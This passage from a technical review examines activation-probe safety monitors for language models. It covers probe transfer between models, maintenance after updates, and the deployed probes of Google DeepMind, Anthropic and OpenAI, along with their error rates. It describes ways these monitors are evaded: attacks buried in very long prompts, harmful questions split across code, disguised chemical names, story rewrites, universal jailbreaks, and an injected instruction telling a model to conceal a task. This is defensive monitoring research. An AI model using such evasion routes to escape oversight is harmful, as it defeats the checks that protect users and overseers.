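| Sadeghi and Becker | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, in all directions | true or false answers; positive or negative reviews | 81–91% of the native probe's AUC above chance |
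| Sudakov and colleagues | 42 ordered pairs of seven models | wrong answers to trivia questions | average AUC of 0.66 to 0.69 |

#### One layer to one layer

Sadeghi and Becker took one layer from each model, at about 44% of its depth, and fitted affine maps on neutral text. They used ridge regression, which penalizes large entries in the matrix. Such a matrix has millions of entries, so without the penalty it could fit noise in the sample.

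Their percentages compare the transferred probe with a probe trained on the receiving model, after subtracting the 0.5 that guessing would score. If the native probe had an AUC of 0.90, keeping 81% to 91% would mean

0.5 + 0.81 × 0.40 = 0.82 to 0.5 + 0.91 × 0.40 = 0.86

This result is impressive for a map trained without examples of the concept, and it supports the idea of shared structure. But a fall from 0.90 to between 0.82 and 0.86 is large for a monitor, and most of Duan's fine-tuning updates caused smaller drops. The tests covered truthfulness in a question-answering dataset and the sentiment of reviews rather than safety monitoring, so the figures for injected instructions or harmful requests could be better or worse.

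#### Many layers to many layers

A one-to-one map requires somebody to decide which layers correspond. The usual choice is the same relative depth. Sudakov and colleagues built a method called MATCHA that learns the correspondence instead. It reconstructs each layer of the probe's model from a weighted mixture of all the layers in the monitored model. With invented weights, layer 12 of one model might be

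0.2 × layer 9 + 0.5 × layer 10 + 0.3 × layer 11

of the other. A matrix shared by all layers then converts the mixture to the right width, and a small neural network adjusts the result. The weights depend on the input, so two prompts can have different layer mixtures.

For each ordered pair of models, they fitted a map from one model's last-token activations to the other's, using about 1,000 varied prompts from LIMA, a public instruction dataset. They then took a probe that detects wrong answers in one model and applied it to the other model's converted activations. The table groups the pairs by number of layers.

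| Method | Equal depth | Onto a shallower model's probe | Onto a deeper model's probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.693 |
| Same training, layers paired by relative depth | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| Separate linear regression for each pair of layers | 0.589 | 0.605 | 0.601 |

MATCHA had the best average in every group, but in the middle column it beat relative depth by only 0.004. It was the best of the eleven methods and variants in 9 of the 42 pairs, while a version without the small neural network was best in 11. The learned mixture of layers therefore seems more useful than the network after it. Results also varied by model. When the probe came from Gemma-2-2B, MATCHA's AUC ranged from 0.566 to 0.641, close to guessing for some pairs.

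An AUC below 0.70 would be too low for an alarm, but the task is an unusually hard test of transfer because whether a model answers a trivia question wrongly depends on what that model knows. A map that perfectly reproduced another model's activations could lead the probe to predict the other model's mistakes. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a probe for harmful requests would transfer.

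Errors can come from the choice of layer as well as from the map that converts the activations. When a probe for Gemma-2-2B was used on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a new probe layer after the conversion raised the AUC from 0.566 to 0.610. Choosing that layer requires labelled examples for the monitored model, and a team that has them could also train a probe directly on that model.

#### What a map requires

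These methods all need activations from both models on the same prompts, so outsiders cannot use them to move a probe to a closed model. Sudakov and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they also had to fit a separate map for each pair of models.

The same requirement weakens the case for transfer between open models. A researcher who can record activations from the new model can run the old labelled texts through it and train a native probe, which usually scores higher than a transferred one. A map is worth considering mainly when the labelled texts are no longer available, for example because the team had to delete them for privacy reasons.

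### A maintenance procedure

Before the update, the team should save the labelled training texts, a labelled test set that it never uses for training, the threshold, and the old model's weights. It should also record the old model's activations on several thousand unlabelled prompts. For 10,000 prompts, one layer and a width of 4,096, these take 82 MB at half precision. Prompts from real traffic are best, with some dangerous ones included, because a map fitted only on harmless text may be inaccurate in the directions the monitor uses.

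The type of change determines how much testing makes sense:

| Change | Minimum response |
|---|---|
| New serving software or numerical precision | Compare scores on a few hundred texts and check the false positive rate |
| Quantization | The same check, plus the labelled test set |
| LoRA, merged LoRA, QLoRA or full fine-tuning | Full retest of every monitor before release |
| New chat template or standing system prompt | Full retest, because the text before the monitored token has changed |
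| New release built on the same base model | Full retest, with the old probe as one candidate |
| Different model family | Train a native probe and choose its layer and threshold again |

For a full retest, these steps go from the cheapest remedy to the most expensive:

1. Run the labelled test set through the updated model and compare the AUC and the share of dangerous texts caught with the old results. The test set should include the type of text that the fine-tuning targeted.
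2. Measure the false positive rate at the old threshold on recent harmless traffic. With 1,000 texts, a true rate of 1% is uncertain by about 0.6 percentage points either way, and with 10,000 by about 0.2.
3. If the AUC has held but the false positive rate has moved, reset the threshold on harmless traffic and measure the share caught again.
4. If the AUC has fallen and the labels describe the texts, record new activations for the old training texts and retrain the probe. The labels are still valid, so this needs no new annotation.
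5. If the training texts are gone, or many monitors share a layer, try realignment. Fit the matrix on one part of the unlabelled prompts and check its accuracy on the rest, then repeat steps 1 and 2 with the repaired monitor.
6. If the labels describe the model's own behaviour, such as whether it lied, generate new responses and label those. Old labels may be wrong for the updated model.

Duan recommends realignment as the default repair, ahead of retraining, because it needs no labels. That order suits a team without its original data. If a team still has the texts and labels, retraining a linear probe takes about as much computation as fitting the realignment matrix, and it does not force the new activations back into the old model's coordinates.

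A team with dozens of monitors may not be able to test them all at once. Duan trained a predictor that ranks monitors by how much an update is expected to damage them, using only information available before the update, such as the layer and the probe's original accuracy. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 on a type of update left out of training, compared with 0.58 for the best simple table of averages. The predictor's advantage shrank to 0.03 on a model left out of training. A team can use such a ranking to decide which monitors to test first, but it still needs to test those with low predicted risk before relying on them.

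## How laboratories built probes for their closed models

The developer of a closed model can read its activations, so it can train a probe on the model directly instead of transferring one from an open model. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have done this, mainly to stop people from using their models for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind trained its probes on short prompts and found that some missed almost every attack hidden in a very long prompt.

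### Cyberattack requests to Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. For example, a student might ask how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, or a programmer might ask for a list of the vulnerabilities in some code. The probes used only the activations for the user's input, taken from every token at one layer halfway through the model.

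The appendix lists 3,175 training examples, none from the long-prompt collections. The test data differed from the training data in ways that matter for a commercial service. Some test prompts contained whole software repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The attacks among these prompts had a harmful request at the beginning, at the end or just before the last repository. Other tests used known jailbreaks, conversations that gradually became malicious, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

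Memory limits gave the researchers a practical reason to leave long prompts out of training. In a model with a hidden width of 4,096, one layer's activations for a million-token prompt take up about 8.2 GB at half precision, so a few dozen such prompts would fill the memory of several processors.

### From token scores to one score

A probe that reads every token computes a score for each one and then has to combine them, which researchers call pooling. Let s_j be the score of token j in a prompt with n tokens. Mean pooling takes the average:

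mean = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n) / n

Attention pooling also computes a relevance value a_j for each token and gives relevant tokens more weight:

attention = Σ e^(a_j) × s_j / Σ e^(a_j)

The hard maximum uses only the highest score:

hard maximum = max over j of s_j

The maximum of rolling means applies attention pooling to every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result:

rolling = max over t of [Σ e^(a_j) × s_j / Σ e^(a_j)], with j running from t − 9 to t

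In the linear probe, s_j is w·x_j, where x_j is the token's activation vector. The other probes first pass x_j through a small neural network, then compute s_j and a_j from its output with two learned weight vectors. They usually have ten such pairs and combine the results.

Anthropic's researchers had already proposed a simpler remedy for long prompts. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained a linear probe on averaged activations but used a moving average when running it:

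m_j = 0.5 × s_j + 0.5 × m_(j−1)

The prompt's score is the highest m_j, so older tokens quickly lose their influence.

In this invented example, the monitor raises an alarm when its output is above 0. Ordinary tokens have s = −2 and a = 0. A harmful passage has ten consecutive tokens with s = 4 and a = 3. The last prompt is harmless but contains one stray token with s = 3 and a = 0.

| Prompt | Mean | Attention | Hard maximum | Moving average | Rolling |
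|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens, 10 of them harmful | 1.0 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 tokens, 10 of them harmful | −1.9 | −1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 harmless tokens, one stray score | −2.0 | −2.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

In the long attack, 990 ordinary tokens pull the mean to −1.9, which is almost what it would be without the harmful passage. Attention pooling gives each harmful token about 20 times the weight of an ordinary one, which is enough to outweigh 10 ordinary tokens but not 990.

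Dilution does not affect the hard maximum, but a single stray score triggers it, and any token in a million-token prompt could produce one. The rolling probe is less sensitive because the stray token's neighbours lower the average. This protection is only partial, because a stray token that also had a = 3 would dominate its window and produce a rolling score of 1.5.

### Results on long prompts

The table shows how often each classifier missed attacks or flagged harmless prompts. The Gemini rows show results for language models that read the text and answer a question about it. The last column gives a weighted test error, explained below.

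| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Story attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% | 14.15% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, run with hard maximum | 0.0% | 43.97% | 2.70% | 3.94% | 21.93% |
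| Rolling probe (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 35.50% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.42% | 0.2% | 20.85% | 33.87% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 20.65% | 2.04% |

The percentages for long attacks fit a test with 231 prompts. The averaged probe would then have missed 229, the attention probe 203 and the selected rolling probe 7. With so few prompts, the rolling probe's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%, but the difference between 7 and 203 is far too large to be due to chance.

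Pooling caused much of the failure, as the moving-average row shows. That probe is trained the same way as the averaged one but caught over 98% of the long attacks, so the token scores must have contained the signal. It was still unusable because it raised false alarms on long prompts and flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity.

In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts but missed attacks. This contradicts their claim that attention probes raise too many alarms on long inputs.

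The rolling probe is a good compromise on length, but it missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and over 40% of the story attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on both, but still missed a fifth of the story attacks.

The probe's 3.03% miss rate also depends on where the researchers set the threshold. In an earlier version of the study, they gave missed attacks less weight when choosing the threshold. The same type of probe then missed 9.96% of long attacks and flagged 0.37% of long harmless prompts.

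#### The weighted error

To compare classifiers on one number, the researchers took a weighted average of the error rates from all nine test sets. They report weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions. The weight on ordinary traffic is high because attacks are rare.

The published totals do not match these weights. The error rates produce those totals only if missed attacks have a weight of 2. With the stated weight of 5, the error would be about 4.2% for the selected probe, 7.3% for the attention probe and 3.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The selected probe would still beat the attention probe, by a wider margin than in the published totals.

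The best probes came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro while using less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. The paper also claims in one place that a variant of the rolling probe outperforms all three language models, but that variant, with a weighted error of 2.50%, beat only Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the smallest of them.

The study's error bars are wide. The researchers trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points, kept the one with the lowest validation error, and estimated how much the result would change with another 100 starting points. The selected probe beat the averaged linear probe in every simulated repetition, the attention probe in more than 99.6% of them, and a design from AlphaEvolve, Google's automated program-search system, in only 51%. The study therefore supports a group of designs that can handle long prompts but does not identify the best one.

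#### Training on long prompts

Adding long prompts to the attention probe's training data reduced its miss rate on such prompts from 87.88% to 1.34%. Training cost 22 times as much, because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory and had to be loaded in pieces.

A team training one probe might accept that cost, but it matters more in a search for new designs. AlphaEvolve, for example, generated and tested about 2,500 probe designs. The final probe, trained only on shorter texts, missed 4.76% of long attacks. However, the search used errors on long prompts as feedback, so this is weaker evidence of generalization than the rolling probe's result.

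### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

Like McKenzie and colleagues, Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade that sends only the probe's uncertain cases to a language model. The monitor passes prompts whose probe score is below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to the language model for a decision.

Combining the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either alone. The error was lowest when Flash checked about 8% of prompts, according to the main text, although an appendix gives about 3% for what seems to be the same setting. Sending more prompts to Flash raised the error, presumably because Flash's answers then replaced correct ones from the probe. A cheaper setting, which cost about one-fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt, still had a lower measured error than Flash alone.

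These gains are less certain than the cost savings because most of the confidence intervals overlap. The researchers also acknowledge that they plotted the cost-error curve by trying thresholds on the test data, which tends to make the best point look slightly better than it would on new prompts.

A cascade also has a weakness that average error does not measure. If an attacker finds a prompt that the probe scores as clearly harmless, the language model never checks it.

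### The same designs on an open model

Kramár and colleagues also tested their probe designs on the base version of the open-weight Gemma-2 9B, using ordinary academic datasets on subjects such as ethics, truthfulness and news topics. The table gives the median AUC across the datasets.

| Probe on Gemma-2 9B | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| Attention probe | 0.983 |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 0.983 |
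| Attention probe with hard maximum | 0.979 |
| Rolling probe | 0.979 |
| Logistic regression from earlier work | 0.951 |
| Linear probe, mean | 0.815 |

On Gemma, the attention probe tied for first with AlphaEvolve's design, slightly ahead of the rolling probe. On Gemini, the attention probe missed 88% of long attacks, while the rolling probe missed 3%. A researcher with only the Gemma results would have had no reason to avoid the attention probe.

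This does not show that the two models behave differently, because the data and the task also changed. The academic tests had no shift from short to long texts, and their training and test examples came from the same sources. The Gemini miss rates also depend on a threshold, unlike AUC. Gemma-2 9B could not have run the same task at full length, because it accepts only 8,192 tokens. An open model with a longer context could have shown whether the failure comes from pooling, as the arithmetic suggests, or from something particular to Gemini.

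The researchers attribute the linear probe's low score to training settings they had tuned for larger probes. Logistic regression, which is also linear, did much better. The same settings may have put the linear probes at a disadvantage on Gemini.

### Anthropic's first comparison

Anthropic had previously protected its models with Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that classify text. They are trained on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, called the constitution. These classifiers were effective but required a lot of computation, so in 2025 Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested whether they could use the main model's activations for some of the classification.

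Anthropic trained several monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. The main model was the largest in what Anthropic calls the Claude 3 Sonnet family, and smaller models in the family served as text classifiers for comparison. The costs in the table are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the models' dimensions secret for commercial reasons.

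| Monitor | Extra computation, as a share of the main model | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.1% | below a text classifier that costs 0.6% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 0.1% | between text classifiers that cost 2% and 9% |
| Linear probe on an added question | 3% | about the same as the moving average |
| Copy of the last layer, retrained | 4.25% | about the same as a text classifier that costs 25% |

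In the third row, the user's prompt is followed by a question about whether the prompt contains harmful biological information, and the probe reads the last token of that question. The monitor in the last row reuses all the layers before the final layer and runs only its own copy of the final layer.

The researchers compared performance at the low false positive rates that a commercial monitor needs, using AUC computed only over rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale.

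They also built two-stage cascades, with each monitor as the first stage and the main model, retrained as a classifier, as the second. Using the moving-average probe or the retrained layer as the first stage reduced the system's compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. Some cascades were slightly more accurate than the retrained main model alone, apparently because the two stages made different mistakes.

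The harmful test prompts included 2,500 from people who had tried to break an earlier defence. None of these people had attacked the probes, so the study does not show how well the probes would resist someone trying to evade them.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a probe-based system against people paid to defeat it. Anthropic's earlier classifiers, which judged prompts and answers separately, had two weaknesses. Attackers could split a harmful question into pieces, for example across functions in a computer program, and ask the model to reassemble it. They could also have the model replace the names of chemicals with harmless words, so that the answer looked innocent on its own. The new system therefore judges the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

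#### Training a probe that runs during the answer

The linear probe combines activations from every layer and scores each token as the model writes. Training it is awkward because each label applies to a whole conversation. A conversation that ends with weapon instructions may begin with a greeting, and an ordinary training method would push the probe to score the greeting as suspicious.

The researchers made two changes. They averaged the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single high score would have less effect. They then weighted the penalty at each position t by

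weight_t = e^(z_t) / Σ e^(z)

where z_t is the averaged score at that position and the sum covers all positions. Suppose a harmful conversation had only two positions, with z = −3 for the greeting and z = 2 for the instructions. The greeting would have a weight of 0.007 and the instructions 0.993. The probe could then score the greeting as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless conversation, by contrast, a high score anywhere would get most of the weight, so training would strongly discourage it. This suits a system in which a single alarm can stop the answer.

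The researchers tested the probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain information about weapons. They set the threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, almost as few as with a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than that classifier did. Using fewer layers or leaving out either training change made the results worse.

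Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than combining two text classifiers. The probe's scores were less correlated with Haiku's than the other text classifier's were, so the probe seems to have added information that the other classifier did not.

#### Cost, refusals and attacks

In the production design, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe monitors every conversation. When its score exceeds a threshold, the Haiku classifier examines the conversation too, and the system computes

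final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic ran this system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, where its decisions did not affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged about 0.05% of conversations. The table compares the full system with three systems that had no probe. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

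| System | Computation, relative to the earlier system | Real traffic refused | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe and text classifier in a cascade | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

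The saving in computation is the clearest result. Anthropic says the new system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the original classifiers. The two accounts roughly agree, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%.

Refusals fell less than Anthropic's main comparison suggests. Anthropic compares the new system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for the original system in 2025, but its own measurement for the earlier classifiers is 0.073%. The cascade without a probe refused even less traffic, at 0.036%. The probe therefore saved a lot of compute but did not reduce refusals compared with the best alternative.

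The attack results are encouraging but uncertain. After 198,000 attempts, which took an estimated 1,736 hours, participants had found one high-risk vulnerability and no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. If the probe system were as vulnerable as the cascade of two text classifiers, that many attempts would produce 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is not evidence of an improvement. Even at the earlier classifiers' rate, which would produce 3.7 on average, the chance of finding at most one would be about 12%. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally skilled, which they were not.

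The bounty programme may also not have attracted the most capable attackers. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two text classifiers, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### Disclosed commercial use

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the deployment of probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. They do not identify the deployed design or give its threshold.

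Anthropic has also used probes for cybersecurity. *Section 3: Cyber* lists probe classifiers among the safeguards against misuse of Claude Mythos Preview. It is a third-party summary of the model's system card, which is a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, is less specific. It describes classifiers that check the inputs and outputs of the company's released models in real time, a description that could cover both probes and text classifiers.

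OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, have activation classifiers, OpenAI's term for its probes, while the smallest, Luna, does not. If the activations suggest that the model may be about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the answer while another model checks it, then resumes or stops it. OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ, which fits the evidence that probes do not transfer unchanged between models. In its September 2026 account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, OpenAI again credits activation classifiers with making the GPT-5.6 safeguards more robust.

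OpenAI's performance figures cover the entire monitoring system. On difficult test sets, the system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases. The card's section on safeguards does not give the false positive rates, the layers the probes read or the share of cases the probes caught on their own. OpenAI acknowledges that the stricter cybersecurity safeguards can inconvenience legitimate users, but readers cannot tell how often without a false positive rate.

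The UK's AI Security Institute tested the GPT-5.6 safeguards with special access, including the classifiers' labels and the exact policy wording. In every round, its testers found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. These results are stronger evidence about the full system than OpenAI's own test sets, but they do not show whether the probes missed the attacks or a later stage let them through after the probes had flagged them.

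### What outsiders cannot check

An outsider can send prompts to a closed model and record which ones it refuses, but the service usually doesn't indicate whether a refusal came from the model's own training, a text classifier or a probe. An outsider therefore cannot measure the probe's accuracy.

Outside researchers cannot fully replicate the published studies. Google has not released the Gemini activations or its cybersecurity test sets, and Kramár and colleagues suspect that some of the test labels are wrong. Anthropic keeps its real traffic private. Outside researchers can reuse the formulas and training methods on open models, but they cannot check the reported error rates.

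Even the developers may not have some of the missing information. A flag rate of 0.05% shows how often a system would intervene, but not how many of those flags are false alarms or how many attacks the system missed. To estimate the number of missed attacks, a developer would have to search the unflagged traffic with a different method, and attacks that evade both methods would remain uncounted.

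## Deciding what an open-model result shows about a closed model

Suppose someone concludes from a monitor's AUC of 0.99 on Mistral 7B that it would protect a chat service running on one of the most capable closed models. Outsiders cannot test that conclusion without the closed model's activations, but they can judge how much of it follows from the result, because it combines several claims that need different evidence.

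### Five claims in one sentence

The claims in the table run from weakest to strongest. If only the first is true, the closed model's developer has to repeat the whole project. If the last is true, the developer can expect the published error rates.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The signal exists in some models | A high AUC on at least one open model, with controls for shortcuts such as length and wording | Good for injected instructions, harmful requests and deception, though it is often unclear what the probes detect |
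| 2. The training recipe works on other models | New probes, trained the same way on other families and on a closed model | Good across open families. Three developers run probes on closed models, but their published recipes differ from TaskTracker's |
| 3. The same layer and pooling are best | Several designs compared on both models, with the same data | Mostly negative. The best layer varies between open models, and a pooling method that did well on Gemma failed on long Gemini prompts |
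| 4. The trained probe carries over | The old probe run on the new model's activations, usually through a fitted map | Often true after a modest update, less so between open families, and unknown for closed models |
| 5. The error rates carry over | False alarms and misses on the closed model, at a fixed threshold, on its own traffic | None from outside the developers. Error rates can change even when the model stays the same |

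Readers can judge a result by going down the table to the first claim for which the evidence is missing or negative. For the Mistral sentence, that is claim 3. The AUC of 0.99 supports claim 1 for injected instructions. The similar results on five other models and the probes that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI run make claim 2 plausible. The sentence could defensibly say that a developer with access to the activations could probably train a useful probe, after choosing its own layer, pooling and threshold. It is still unknown how many attacks that probe would miss.

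Claim 5 does not depend on claims 3 and 4. A developer can train a new probe with different settings and measure its error rates directly, so the old probe's failure to transfer is no reason to give up on the method.

### Differences that open models can and cannot reproduce

Many of the differences between Mistral 7B and a current assistant are unrelated to whether the weights are open. The first Mistral 7B accepts about 8,000 tokens and answers without writing out any reasoning, and in the TaskTracker study it used no tools. Newer open models can fill these gaps. Meta advertises a context of 10 million tokens for Llama 4 Scout, so researchers could use that model to repeat the long-prompt test that Gemini's simpler probes failed. For tool use, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B as an agent on AgentDojo's office tasks and on browser tasks in a customer-management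 program.

Reasoning before the answer could matter more than either. A probe at the last prompt token gives its score before the reasoning starts, and the model may then write thousands of tokens that lead it to refuse or comply. None of the six TaskTracker models reasons at length before answering, so the study provides no evidence on this. Researchers could test it on open reasoning models such as Kimi K2 Thinking and gpt-oss.

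Researchers can imitate the general type of safety training a closed model received, but they cannot reproduce the developer's own examples and methods. For instance, they can compare open models that refuse often with ones that refuse rarely, and check whether a probe's scores vary with the refusal rate.

Undisclosed architecture poses much the same problem. A researcher can test dense models and mixtures of experts of many sizes, but cannot confirm that the closed model falls within that range. This is a serious obstacle to claims 3 and 4, which depend on particular layers and directions. The obstacle is smaller for claim 2, because Kramár and colleagues trained their Gemini probes on residual-stream activations from a middle layer, as they might have done with any open model.

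Real traffic is the hardest to reproduce. WildChat, the public chat collection that both Abdelnabi and colleagues and Anthropic used, contains real conversations with ChatGPT. But its users agreed to have their chats published, which someone planning a cyberattack would probably not do. Only the operator can estimate what share of its traffic is harmful, and the usefulness of an alarm depends heavily on that share.

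Capability is a separate issue, because a weak model may be unable to show the behaviour that would defeat the monitor. Abdelnabi and colleagues tried an injected instruction that told the model to carry out a new task and never mention it. On Llama-3 8B, the average distance measured by their triplet network rose from 1.30 to 1.40, so the attack became slightly easier to detect. However, all the open models mentioned the injected task when asked, so the test did not include a model that successfully hid one. The researchers leave open whether real concealment would weaken the signal. A more capable assistant might be able to hide the task, and further testing on Llama-3 8B would not reveal any resulting weakness in the monitor.

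### How far open models trail

The research organisation Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026, Epoch estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up once its score is not significantly lower than the closed model's. If the open model had to score higher, the lag would be six months.

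| Model | Access | Index score | Monitor research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | open | 111.4 | TaskTracker |
| Llama-3 8B | open | 115.9 | TaskTracker |
| Phi-3 mini | open | 116.6 | TaskTracker |
| Mixtral 8x7B | open | 117.7 | TaskTracker |
| Phi-3 medium | open | 120.8 | TaskTracker |
| Llama-3 70B | open | 122.7 | TaskTracker |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | closed | 126.0 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | closed | 140.4 | Google DeepMind's cyberattack probes |
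| gpt-oss-120b | open | 140.8 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | closed | 147.2 | Anthropic's production probe |
| Kimi K2.6 | open | 151.6 | |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | closed | 159.4 | |

The lower half of the table gives some support to the optimistic view that a result on a leading open model is a reasonable preview of what the developer of a closed model would find. The open gpt-oss-120b scores about the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash, the closed model in Google DeepMind's published probe study, and Kimi K2.6 scores higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic guards with a probe. Researchers can therefore download models at least as capable as the closed ones for which developers have published detailed probe results. Similar findings have also recurred across model families, and probes usually get a clearer signal from larger models.

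The upper half supports the sceptic. Mistral 7B is 48 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, six times the average gap between the open and closed frontiers. All six TaskTracker models score below the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023. Researchers also still use small, old models. The agent in Gao's October 2026 paper runs on a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024.

The four-month figure may be too low as well. According to Epoch AI, open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and closed developers do not always release their strongest models. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. For cyberattack skills, where developers already use probes, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute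 (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Abilities can change greatly in a few months. In April 2026 alone, AISI saw two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, make some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different studies. The four-month lag is relevant to work on large, recent open models, such as Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes on Kimi K3, but not to a result on Mistral 7B. Even equal scores would remove only one objection, because the index measures performance, and two models that perform equally well may still represent danger at different depths and along different directions.

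### The false-alarm sum

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.7% of short harmless prompts and missed 8.58% of short attacks. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is harmful. A million prompts then contain 100 attacks and 999,900 harmless prompts:

true alarms = 100 × (1 − 0.0858) ≈ 91

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.007 ≈ 7,000

If the operator blocked every flagged prompt, it would turn away about 77 harmless prompts for each attack it stopped.

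The fraction of alarms that are real depends heavily on the assumed share of harmful prompts. With the same probe, about one alarm in 9 is real if one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, but only about one in 770 is real if one prompt in 100,000 is harmful. The 0.7% false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it comes from coding prompts, and the rate on ordinary chat could be higher or lower.

A second classifier can remove many of the false alarms. On the same test prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% of the harmless ones and missed 8.58% of the attacks. If the operator acts only when both the probe and Flash raise an alarm, it still catches at least 82 of the 100 attacks. About 21 false alarms remain if the two classifiers' mistakes are unrelated, but 3,000 remain if the probe also flags every harmless prompt that Flash flags. The developer can't tell from the separate error rates which figure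 is closer to the truth, and has to run both classifiers on the same traffic to find out.

For half the alarms from the probe alone to be real, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009% while it still caught 91 attacks. An AUC of 0.99 does not show whether a monitor can do this. Suppose 1% of harmless texts score higher than every dangerous text, and the other 99% score lower than every dangerous text. The AUC is 0.99, but any threshold that catches a dangerous text also flags at least 1% of harmless texts, which means about 10,000 false alarms in a million prompts.

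### From a good score to a working alarm

Gao, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, tested how well monitors with high AUCs work as alarms. The four tasks were recognising high-stakes messages, predicting whether a model would refuse a request, predicting whether an AgentDojo agent would carry out an injected instruction, and predicting whether a browser agent would fail at its task. For each task, Gao set thresholds on one group of harmless cases, aiming to limit false alarms to 5% and 10%, then applied them unchanged to a separate test set.

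| Task and probe | AUC | Caught at the 5% limit | Caught at the 10% limit | Actual false alarm rate at the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | 0.945 | 50.0% | 64.6% | 2.0% |
| Refusals | 0.934 | 71.9% | 77.8% | 8.7% |
| AgentDojo, averaged activations | 0.922 | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, last token | 0.803 | 5.3% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
| Browser agent | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

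In the AgentDojo test, the agent attempted each case ten times. The probe with averaged activations had an AUC of 0.922 over individual attempts, but at the 5% limit it caught none of the 38 cases in which at least one attempt went wrong. (The last-token probe's AUC of 0.803 counts whole cases, so the two AUCs are not directly comparable.)

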